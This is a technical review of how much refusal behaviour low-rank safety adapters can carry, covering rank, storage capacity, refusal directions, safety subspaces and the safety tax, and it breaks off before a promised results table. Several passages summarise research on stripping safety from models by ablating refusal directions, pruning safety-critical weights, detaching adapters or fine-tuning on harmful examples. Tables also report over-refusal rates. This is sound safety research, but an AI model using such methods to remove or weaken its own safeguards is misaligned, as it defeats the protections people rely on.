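# How much safety behaviour a low-rank adapter can reliably carry

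## What a low-rank adapter is and what safety training puts in it

A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a language model behaves while the model's own weights stay fixed. Researchers at Microsoft introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in 2021 as a way to fit a large model to a task, such as summarising conversations or turning questions into database queries, with less computation. Developers have since used it to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Adapters trained for that purpose are called safety adapters, and those trained for ordinary uses, such as medicine or code, are called task adapters.

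A safety adapter takes little compute to train, and because it changes the model so little, it may not affect the model's other abilities. But it may be too small to carry a behaviour that has to work on any harmful request a user might think of.

### The update and its size

A language model turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are tables of numbers set by training. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns a vector of k numbers into a vector of d numbers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes six such matrices in each layer of GPT-3. Four are in the attention module, which moves information between words, and two are in the feed-forward network, which works on each word's vector separately. Full fine-tuning is further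 training in which every weight may change, including every entry of these six matrices.

LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. Whoever builds the adapter chooses the rank r, which is usually far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

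The rank limits the correction because A reduces the k incoming numbers to r numbers before B expands them to d. At rank 1, A is a single row, and multiplying the input by it gives one number, which measures how strongly the input points along one direction. B is a single column, and the layer's output shifts along that column in proportion to the number. At rank 16, the correction is the sum of sixteen such row-and-column pairs. Even a rank-1 adapter has a pair in every matrix it covers, so the model as a whole gets many of them.

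Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces at right angles to one another, and its singular values are the strengths of those pieces. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. An arbitrary 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have 4,096 of them, while BA can have at most r. Most of a matrix's strength can still lie in fewer pieces than its rank. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1 has rank 3, but its first piece holds about 99% of its squared size, so a rank-1 matrix would approximate it closely. If the change that teaches refusal is similarly concentrated, a tiny adapter can hold it. Earlier research gives some reason to hope so, because it traced much of refusal to one or a few directions in a model's internal activations.

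A rank-r adapter for a d by k matrix needs r(d + k) numbers in place of the matrix's dk. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-1 adapter for it needs one row and one column of 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 in all, which is 1/2,048 of the full matrix. A rank-16 adapter needs 131,072, or 1/128.

Rank-1 adapters on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million parameters in total, compared with the model's 8 billion, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines. Adapter files are therefore small. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the manual for a widely used adapter library, describes a 6.3-megabyte adapter for a model with 350 million parameters.

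The scale α sets how strongly the correction acts. Dividing by r turns the sum of r pieces into an average. Each piece has the same expected change at the first training step, so the average does not grow with the rank. A learning rate (the size of each training step) that works for one rank therefore roughly works for another. Thinking Machines derive this and find that it holds well early in training but less well later.

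In practice people fix α. Thinking Machines use 32, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, use 16. With α at 16, the formula multiplies BA by 16 at rank 1 and by 1 at rank 16. Some adapters instead divide α by the square root of r, an option described on Hugging Face's *LoRA* library page. That would make the factor 4 at rank 16. Two adapters of the same rank may therefore differ a good deal in how strongly they affect the model, and a reported rank is hard to interpret without the α and learning rate used with it.

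### How training installs a refusal

LoRA restricts the rank of the update and works with any training objective, whether or not it concerns safety, so the values in A and B depend on the data and the objective.

The simplest method is supervised training on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of this kind called DirectRefusal. In one of its milder examples, the request is "Say something bad" and the target reply opens with "I can't fulfill that request." The dataset is for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, so a fixed line of thought, "I should not answer this question!", precedes each reply. Training raises the probability of each word of the target, given the request and the words before it.

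This training is quick. Even full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model took Huang and colleagues only about ten minutes on eight GPUs, for five passes over 1,000 examples. But every target response in such a dataset is a refusal, so the data don't show where refusing should stop.

Preference training uses two answers to the same request, with the better one labelled. Direct preference optimisation, a common version, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Other versions first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. Either way, the training data includes an example of what to avoid, which a plain request-and-refusal pair lacks.

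In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The grader's criteria matter a great deal. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores four things separately: whether the model's reasoning assesses the safety of the request, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer is still useful. Removing the score for harmful content reduced the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful questions, from 99.6% to 78.2%.

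The choice of method seems to matter less than the training signal. In the same study's comparison on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the supervised method STAR-1 averaged 82.8 on the safety tests, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a single safety score averaged 83.5. The four-part score raised the average to 92.8.

The methods differ in how much information an adapter has to absorb. Supervised training supplies some information with every word of the target, while Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning supplies about one bit per answer. In their example, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each supply 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in their reinforcement learning experiments, which were on mathematics. Whether that result carries over to refusal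 is a separate question, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect the adapter to run out of capacity. Xue and Mirzasoleiman nevertheless chose supervised training for their safety adapters because it is simpler and cheaper and needs no reward model.

### Separate or merged, and on top of what

A developer can keep a finished adapter in its own file. The software then loads the adapter with the model, computes Wx and (α/r)BAx for each input x, and adds the results. The developer can also merge the adapter into the model by computing W' once and storing it in place of W. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, and it gives the same outputs as the model with the adapter attached, apart from rounding.

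Anyone who still has the adapter can undo a merge by subtracting (α/r)BA, which restores W. Hugging Face's library has one command that merges the adapter and discards it, another that merges it but keeps a copy so that the merge can be undone, and a third that removes an unmerged adapter and returns the original model. Easy removal is convenient for a task adapter, but removing a safety adapter leaves the model with only the safety behaviour it had before the adapter was trained.

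Many researchers use "base" for a model without safety training and "instruct" for a model that has had some. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort their experiments this way in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. But here, the base model is whichever model the adapter is added to, with or without earlier safety training.

Huang and colleagues' measurements show how far apart two such starting points can be. Qwen-32B-instruct, which had already learned to refuse most harmful requests, gave harmful answers to 16.7% of their test questions. A reasoning model made from it, s1.1-32B, gave harmful answers to 60.4%. If a separate safety adapter brought each model down to 1%, the scores would be identical, but the second adapter would have reduced harmful answers by far more, and detaching it would return the rate to 60.4% rather than 16.7%. Results for a safety adapter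 should therefore be reported with the base model's own score.

### What the scores measure

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate: the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers harmfully. Lower is better, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026)

A study by researchers at Huawei compares 32 models on it. The word "attack" can mislead because only some test sets consist of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Others ask harmful questions outright.

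The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the questions and on how the answers are judged. Huang and colleagues put 1,000 questions to each model and had a moderation model label the answers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman use different questions and a different judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B. Some studies count every answer that is not a recognised refusal as harmful, so a muddled but harmless reply raises the rate. Rates from different studies are therefore rarely comparable.

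A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, is the check on this. Tests for it use harmless prompts that look harmful on the surface, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Sun and colleagues report both sides for several versions of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Safety training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered safely |
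|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts in training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Adding harmless prompts to the training data more than halved over-refusal but lowered safety by about three points. The model still refused more than a fifth of the harmless test prompts, which were chosen to be difficult.

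The safety tax is the loss of reasoning or other ability that safety training causes. The idea is older than reasoning models: *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces it to work from 2021 on an "alignment tax". Sun and colleagues define it as

tax = max(0, J(before) − J(after))

where J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks. A model that improves pays no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more widely, for losses in conversation and other general abilities too.

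Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. Training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal cut its harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average reasoning accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, lower than before it had any reasoning training. Training on SafeChain, whose examples contain long and varied reasoning, lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left harmful answers at 30.8%. Huang and colleagues got these results with full fine-tuning. Much of the interest in safety adapters comes from the possibility that a smaller update would produce the same refusals with less loss of accuracy.

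### Three questions in one

How much safety behaviour an adapter can reliably carry depends on three things that need separate evidence.

One question is whether the adapter can express the behaviour, that is, whether some choice of A and B at the given rank makes the model refuse what it should, and whether training finds that choice. This is mostly a matter of linear algebra and capacity, and low training error is strong evidence that the adapter can.

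Another question is whether the behaviour holds on new prompts. An adapter with enough capacity to learn refusal may still learn something narrower, such as reacting to the phrasing of its training examples. Xue and Mirzasoleiman partly check for this by testing on unseen harmful questions, but they leave out jailbreaks, arguing that these need defences beyond safety training. Their results therefore cannot show how well an adapter holds up against someone trying to get around it.

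The last is whether the behaviour survives changes to the system. These changes don't require an attacker, since developers themselves fine-tune models again, merge other adapters into them, or run them without the safety file. Training meant only to improve reasoning raised harmful answers from 16.7% in Qwen-32B-instruct to 60.4% in s1.1-32B.

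## Estimating how large an update the behaviour needs

Developers have to choose a safety adapter's rank before training, so it helps to know roughly how large an update refusal requires. An adapter might lack the capacity to store what the training data contains, or it might have the capacity but too few independent directions to turn that data into a behaviour. Storage capacity is easier to measure than the number of directions a behaviour needs.

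### How many bits an adapter can store

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, July 2026) contains the most direct measurements, taken by training adapters to memorise random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), each picked at random from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits of information, and each sequence carries 704. One sequence gives no clue to another, so a model can beat random guessing only on sequences it has stored.

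Tan and colleagues counted the stored bits using the probability p that the adapted model gives a sequence, because a model can encode the sequence in −log₂ p bits. If training shortens this encoding from 704 bits to 100, the adapter holds 604 bits of the sequence. They added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped growing, then divided that total by the number of trained parameters. One rank-16 adapter with 197,000 parameters was full at about 620,000 bits, since it stored that amount from a training set of 1.4 million bits and the same amount from a set twice that size.

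With longer training, that adapter reached 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. A rank-1 adapter reached 2.4 on that model, and rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reached 2.0 to 2.5. These figures are lower bounds, because the totals were still rising slowly when training stopped. They also depend on placement, since adapters on feed-forward matrices stored more than adapters on attention matrices with the same number of parameters.

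A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 42 million parameters. Each of the model's 32 layers has seven matrices: two of 4,096 by 4,096, two of 1,024 by 4,096, and three with dimensions 4,096 and 14,336. Their rows and columns add up to 81,920 per layer, and the adapter has 16 parameters for each row and column, which gives 81,920 × 32 × 16 = 41,943,040 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter can store about 84 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

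The other example is the smallest adapter that Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried, a rank-1 adapter for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It modifies the up projection in 16 of the model's 48 layers. This feed-forward matrix expands a vector of 5,120 numbers to 13,824, so the adapter has (5,120 + 13,824) × 16 = 303,104 parameters and can store about 606,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes.

Even 76 kilobytes is a lot for a refusal dataset. Huang and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, so that size allows about 606 bits per example. This is nearly enough to store a random sequence of 64 tokens, and refusals are much more predictable than random tokens. DirectRefusal's fixed line of thought also needs to be stored only once.

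But an adapter that had memorised all 1,000 pairs might refuse those 1,000 requests and no others. A rule that covered every harmful request could take far fewer bits and be far more useful. Tan and colleagues, for example, trained a rank-4 adapter, with room for more than 4 million bits, on 2,000 three-digit additions. Accuracy on unseen additions rose from 77% to about 95%, while the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples. It had learned mostly general information, which a count of memorised bits leaves out.

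In another of their experiments, an adapter attached to a network with random weights stored 3.23 bits per parameter when training could also rescale the network's outputs, compared with 2.96 on a trained network with the same rescaling. A random network cannot understand a request or judge whether it is harmful. Storage capacity can therefore show that an adapter is too small for its data, but not how safe the adapter makes a model.

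### How many directions refusal uses

Another way to estimate the update's size is to examine how refusal works in models that already refuse. At each layer, a language model holds a vector of activations for each token, and the layer's attention module and feed-forward network both add to it. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening the direction of this difference made a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer many harmful ones. If refusal depended only on that direction, rank 1 would seem the natural size for a safety adapter.

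*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later reported whole cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every mixture, with no negative weights, of a few directions at right angles. It counts as a refusal cone only if the mixtures control refusal too, which the researchers checked by sampling 256 mixtures from each cone. The weakest mixtures worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, and on the smallest Gemma model performance dropped sharply beyond four. Performance declined less in larger Qwen models, plausibly because their activation vectors are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model, 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one), which leaves room for more distinct directions.

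Directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for, and found, several directions that can each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. Each new direction had less effect than those before it, but on the smallest Gemma model four of them together affected refusal more than Arditi and colleagues' single direction did. So refusal in these models seems to depend on a handful of partly separate directions.

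All of this concerns refusals of harmful requests. Models also decline requests that are too vague, that call for a licensed professional, or that ask for something they cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so most of the directions are clearly related but not the same, and several pairs were close to 0.

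Adding any of the 11 directions to the activations nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, half of which the model ought to refuse. On Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% on the harmful prompts and between 93% and 100% on the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction from incomplete requests had a weaker effect. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. One led to refusals on the grounds that the model is not human, and another to refusals that mentioned the law. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into smaller features, and found a core that all 11 kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features specific to one style or subject.

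Removing refusal directions gave less uniform results. On Gemma, removing a direction taken from a single kind of refusal undid at most 14% of the refusals of harmful prompts, while removing one computed from all 11 kinds together undid 81%. Switching refusal on is apparently easier than switching it off, which is encouraging for training a small safety adapter. But a constant push along a refusal direction makes a model refuse nearly everything, so an adapter must also learn which prompts to refuse.

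The number of directions a behaviour occupies in the activations doesn't convert directly into the rank an adapter needs. Even if refusal spans five dimensions, an adapter doesn't necessarily need rank 5. A rank-1 update to the up projection shifts the feed-forward network's inner vector along one fixed column. In Qwen and Llama models, the network then multiplies that inner vector, number by number, with a second vector that depends on the input, before compressing the result back to normal length. The same column can therefore produce different output directions for different inputs. A "rank-1" adapter with one such column in each of 16 layers can use far more than one direction.

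### A linear model of rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman study the problem theoretically, using a single matrix in place of the language model and asking what happens when a rank-r update teaches it a new task. Each task is a matrix Θ that maps inputs to correct outputs. The base task, Θ_base, represents the ability to preserve, such as reasoning, and the fine-tuning task, Θ_ft, represents safety. Training starts from Θ_base and minimises the squared error on the fine-tuning task. C is the error of a matrix that outputs zero for every input, so a loss of C means that the matrix has learned nothing about the task.

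They make three assumptions:

- The two tasks use input directions at right angles to each other.
- Each task's inputs also contain some noise in all other directions, and this noise is much weaker than the other task's signal.
- The weakest piece of Θ_ft is strong enough, relative to the noise, that learning it lowers the loss more than changing any piece of Θ_base would. Only the bound on damage below needs this.

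Forgetting happens because the fine-tuning inputs contain a little noise in the directions that the base task uses. Θ_base turns this noise into output error, which raises the fine-tuning loss. Erasing Θ_base therefore lowers the loss slightly, and full fine-tuning can erase all of it. At the end of training, the fully fine-tuned model has a loss of 0 on the fine-tuning task and at least C on the base task.

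A rank-r update can change only r pieces. Whether that is enough depends on the intrinsic dimension of Θ_ft, which measures how many directions hold most of a matrix's size:

intdim(Θ) = (sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

A matrix with ten equal singular values has an intrinsic dimension of 10. For singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 it is only 1.01. No single piece can hold more than 1/intdim of the matrix's squared size, so r pieces hold at most r/intdim of it. Whatever they miss remains as error:

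fine-tuning loss ≥ C(1 − r/intdim(Θ_ft))

The lower bound on the remaining error is zero once the adapter's rank r reaches the intrinsic dimension. If safety had an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, a rank-1 adapter would leave at least 17% of the error, and a rank-2 adapter could in principle remove it all. At an intrinsic dimension of 50, rank 1 would leave at least 98% and rank 16 at least 68%.

The intrinsic dimension of the update that full fine-tuning makes is a poor guide to how large an adapter needs to be. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured it for safety training of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and got about 40 to 100 in most layers. If an adapter had to reproduce that whole update, rank 1 would miss at least 97.5% of it. Yet with a rank-1 adapter, the model refused about as reliably as it did after full fine-tuning, so most of what full fine-tuning changed must have been unnecessary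 for refusal.

Too high a rank has its own cost in this model. Training first spends its r pieces on building Θ_ft. Any pieces left over go into erasing the strongest parts of Θ_base, because that still lowers the fine-tuning loss a little. Call the number of leftover pieces Δ, which is r minus the rank of Θ_ft. Each can erase at most 1/intdim(Θ_base) of the base task, so, apart from terms that vanish as the noise does,

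base-task loss ≤ C × Δ/intdim(Θ_base)

Here are the limits if safety needs exactly rank 1, for two intrinsic dimensions of the base task that Xue and Mirzasoleiman use in their simulations:

| Adapter rank | Leftover pieces (Δ) | Largest base-task loss, intdim 15.5 | Largest base-task loss, intdim 118.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% of C | 0% of C |
| 2 | 1 | 6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 19% | 2.5% |
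| 16 | 15 | 97% | 13% |

A badly chosen rank does much less damage to an ability spread over many directions than to one concentrated in a few. The damage is at least C × Δ divided by the full rank of Θ_base, so any excess rank does some damage.

The simulations showed the same pattern. Xue and Mirzasoleiman fixed safety's intrinsic dimension at 1.2 and looked for ranks that kept both losses at or below 0.05. No rank did so when the base task's intrinsic dimension was also 1.2. A narrow range of ranks worked when it was 15.5, and a wide range when it was 118.5. These runs are useful because the theorem about damage requires r to be at least the full rank of Θ_ft. The simulated matrices had singular values that shrink gradually, as those of matrices learned from real data usually do. Such a matrix can have full rank even when a few components account for nearly all of its size. Read strictly,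 the theorem would then require a full-rank adapter.

It is unclear how far this theory applies to a language model. The theory has one matrix and no nonlinear steps, while an adapter changes dozens or hundreds of matrices. It describes training that runs to the end, but people stop after a few passes, perhaps before the leftover rank has done much harm. Its losses are squared errors, so it has no counterpart to over-refusal or jailbreaks. The whole prediction also depends on the intrinsic dimension of reasoning, which has no known value. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that it is plausibly high because reasoning is complex, which is a reasonable intuition but not a measurement.

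They tested the prediction once on a real model. Following instructions is presumably simpler than reasoning, so an adapter should damage it more. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for safety, an adapter no longer gave a good balance between safety and ability on three instruction-following tests, which fits the theory. But this model was also much smaller than the 7- to 14-billion-parameter reasoning models in their main experiments, so its size, rather than the type of ability, may explain the result.

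The assumption that safety and reasoning use input directions at right angles to each other deserves the most attention. If they share some directions but need different outputs from them, no single matrix can produce both, whatever the rank of the update. Several groups have looked in real models for a separate safety subspace (a set of directions that matters for safety and for little else), and they disagree about whether it exists.

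### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

The best-known evidence for a separate subspace comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied Llama-2-chat models, which had extensive safety training. They used a set of refusals and a set of ordinary instructions with answers to score how much each part of the weights contributed to each kind of response. They then isolated the parts that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

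Those parts made up about 3% of the individual weights or, counted as rank-1 pieces, fewer than 100 of the 4,096 in a matrix. Removing them raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. In one configuration, removing six pieces per matrix raised attack success to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

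The isolating step was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the one component that contributed most to refusals, without first setting aside what ordinary answers also needed, accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. That component evidently contributed a lot to the model's general ability as well. Their attack success rate counts every reply that is not a recognised refusal, so part of the measured loss of safety may come from garbled text.

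Wei and colleagues show that refusal in a finished model depends on a small part of its weights, but this doesn't establish that a small adapter can create refusal. Another of their experiments suggests that changes to other weights can also alter refusal. They froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest on 50 ordinary examples. With nearly half of all weights frozen, attack success still reached 91%, the same as with none frozen.

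Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, test more directly what a small addition can do. They took safety-trained models, damaged them by fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and then trained them for ten passes on a single request and refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after the damage and fell to 0% after the repair. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 12.1% to 98.8% and fell to 10.0%, and in Mistral-7B it rose from 23.6% to 98.5% and fell to 16.4%. The repaired models kept almost all of their performance on ordinary tasks.

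To explain this, they examined the gradient, which is the change that training on the refusal would make to the weights. Its 20 strongest pieces held between 86% and 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. The gradient from one general refusal also overlapped with the average gradient from 256 refusals, at 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical subspaces. Editing the weights with only the 20 strongest pieces restored safety to its level before the damage.

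The concentration of the gradient is weaker evidence than it looks. For any weight matrix, the gradient from one example is a sum of rank-1 pieces, one for each token, so a short example has a low-rank gradient whatever its subject. To show that safety is special, one would have to find that gradients from equally short ordinary examples are less concentrated. The overlap between gradients from different refusals is more informative, although some of it may arise because refusals tend to use the same words.

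The successful edit with 20 pieces is the strongest part of Zhang and colleagues' case because it tests behaviour. But the edit repaired models that had already learned to refuse before they were damaged. It returned each model roughly to its original level of safety, and Mistral, the least safe of the three before the damage, was again the least safe after the repair. Twenty pieces were enough to restore refusal, but this result doesn't establish how many it would take to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it.

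By contrast, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and took the strongest directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They then trained the safe model further, either on mathematics or on harmful answers. About the same share of each update's size lay in the candidate subspace, whereas the harmful training would have been expected to have a larger share there if the subspace were specific to safety. When the researchers kept only the part of an update inside the subspace, it had an unusually strong effect in both cases, improving mathematics after the mathematics training and raising harmfulness after the harmful training.

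They next trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then tried to filter the harm out of the update. The full update raised Qwen2.5-3B's mathematical accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. One filtered version kept 58% of the gain in accuracy and 56% of the rise in harm. With the same filter, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better, but the 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, losing most of the gain in accuracy while keeping more than half of the harm. These results are evidence against defences that rely on filtering updates in this way.

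In a third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the updates with each other. Safety training and harmful training have opposite effects on behaviour, so a shared safety subspace should have made their updates the most similar pair, but they never were. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most in models with general alignment training, and the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most in models trained purely for safety. In the last experiment, they compared activations and found that those for two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to those for mathematics problems.

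The four experiments are good evidence against the idea that one can identify safety behaviour from the strongest directions of a safety update, but weaker evidence against smaller structures. They examine only the directions that carry most of an update's or an activation's size, and a refusal direction could carry little of that size and still control the answer. The result on activations is therefore compatible with the refusal cones. The experiments also do not repeat Wei and colleagues' step of first removing what is needed for ordinary answers.

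The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues, like Ponkshe and colleagues, found that the strongest safety piece is important for everything else. They differ on whether anything specific to safety remains once the shared part is removed. The six-piece result in Llama-2 suggests that something does, at least in that family. The linear model's assumption that safety as a whole sits in its own low-dimensional subspace looks wrong.

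### Why a small update can still work

A small adapter needs a way to recognise harmful requests and a way to trigger refusals, both of which the base model may already have. Safety doesn't need a subspace of its own. Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues showing that even models without instruction training refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. On that view, safety training strengthens existing mechanisms, which takes a much smaller change than building them.

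A rank-1 update has a single row A and a single column B. In an invented example, a model refuses whenever its activation along some refusal direction exceeds 5. A typical harmful request reaches 4 and a typical harmless one reaches 1, so the model answers both. If A gives 2 for the harmful request and 0.2 for the harmless one, and B points along the refusal direction, the activations become 6 and 1.2, and the model refuses only the harmful request. The model can still use the directions in A and B for mathematics, translation and everything else, as long as ordinary inputs produce only a small shift.

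The change can also be small because the opening words of a reply, such as "Sure" or "I am sorry", strongly affect what follows, as Wei and colleagues note. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and with compliance otherwise. To raise the refusal rate to 90%, an adapter has to increase the model's internal score for the refusing opening, relative to the complying one, by about 4.4 (the natural logarithm of 81, the factor by which the odds change). The model then writes most of the rest of the refusal by itself.

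The adapter's input matrix, A, is probably harder to get right than its output matrix, B. Joad and colleagues' steering, which amounts to having B without A, made Gemma refuse almost every harmless prompt. A useful adapter has to separate a request for a poison's antidote from a request for the poison. If the base model already represents that difference along a few directions, a few rows of A can detect it. Otherwise, the adapter must combine many weaker cues, and may need more rank or more layers than the number of refusal directions would suggest.

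Training on something unrelated can also shift the shared directions and weaken the refusal, and an adapter that activates too readily will disturb ordinary answers.

For a model that already has some safety training, a sensible first guess is a rank between 1 and about 20. The cones and the linear model support the lower end of that range, and the 20-piece repairs support the upper end. The guess is less reliable for a model with little or no safety training, because the cones, the 11 kinds of refusal and the repairs all come from models that had already learned to refuse. For such a model, the range is better treated as a minimum.

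## Training a safety adapter and choosing its rank

A rank between 1 and about 20 is only a first guess, but training runs are short enough that a developer can try several ranks and keep the best one.

### The procedure

Before training, the developer should score the base model on three sets of prompts: harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and ordinary tasks such as mathematics. Without these scores, the developer can't tell what the adapter changed.

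The training dataset can be small. DirectRefusal has 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and other datasets have a few thousand. Adding harmless requests with helpful answers gives the adapter examples of when not to refuse. Supervised training on these pairs is the sensible first choice because it has so far produced safer adapters than preference training.

Developers have to choose rank, scale and learning rate together. Raising the rank with α fixed lowers the multiplier α/r, so a developer who changes only the rank may mistake an effect of the multiplier for an effect of the rank. Trying two or three learning rates at each rank makes the comparison of ranks fairer.

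The number of epochs (passes through the training data) matters less if the developer saves a checkpoint after each one and scores them all. A checkpoint that answers 5% of harmful requests and solves 60% of mathematics problems can be rejected if another answers 4% and solves 61%. The checkpoints left after all such comparisons form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them means deciding how much ability to give up for how much safety. The prompts used for choosing should differ from those used for the final score, since the best score among ten checkpoints is partly due to luck.

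### Rank 1 on reasoning models

The main evidence for very low ranks comes from Xue and Mirzasoleiman. They used three reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. They trained each model on DirectRefusal twice, once with full fine-tuning for five epochs and once with a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward matrices for ten. Both used a learning rate of 0.00005.

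They scored every checkpoint on safety and reasoning. The safety tests were StrongREJECT, which has 310 requests that violate usage policies, and BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. The reasoning tests were the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the GPQA science questions, and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. For reasoning, they sampled eight answers to each question and averaged the accuracy.

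The original models reasoned well but were unsafe. Full fine-tuning made them much safer but noticeably worse at reasoning. The rank-1 adapters made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did, with reasoning accuracy close to the original. This held for all three models and both safety tests. The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on programming and the Llama model did slightly worse on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved across the reasoning tests.

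Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the rank on the 14-billion-parameter model, again adapting only the feed-forward matrices. Rank 1 had the best Pareto frontier on AIME and one close to the best on GPQA. This is good evidence that rank 1 is enough for this model and these refusals. The evidence that higher ranks are worse is weaker, because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and each is worth more than three percentage points.

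The comparison with full fine-tuning may also make the adapters look better than they are. Full fine-tuning usually needs a lower learning rate than an adapter, because too high a rate degrades the model's existing abilities. Using the same rate for both could have exaggerated the damage from full fine-tuning. The adapters also had ten checkpoints from which to choose a good balance, while full fine-tuning had five.

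Some of the apparent loss of reasoning ability was probably over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that fully fine-tuned models would often refuse programming questions unless the test software wrote the opening of the answer. They removed that opening, which makes the test fairer to reasoning models but means that a refusal counts as a wrong answer, even though the model might have been able to solve the problem. The adapters evidently refused far fewer ordinary questions, but the study didn't test for over-refusal, so it is unclear how they would treat harmless requests that look harmful.

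The tests also leave out jailbreaks, so the rank 1 finding covers only direct harmful requests, which are the easiest to recognise.

### Adapters trained against jailbreaks

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses about 4,000 examples from SafeEdit-Train, a dataset of harmful requests combined with 15 types of jailbreak. Each request comes with a safe reply written by GPT-4 and an unsafe reply, so the same data can be used for both supervised and preference training. Some of the full fine-tuning runs also included 12,000 ordinary examples to protect the model's other abilities, but none of the adapter runs did.

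These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts, MATH-500 tests competition mathematics, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

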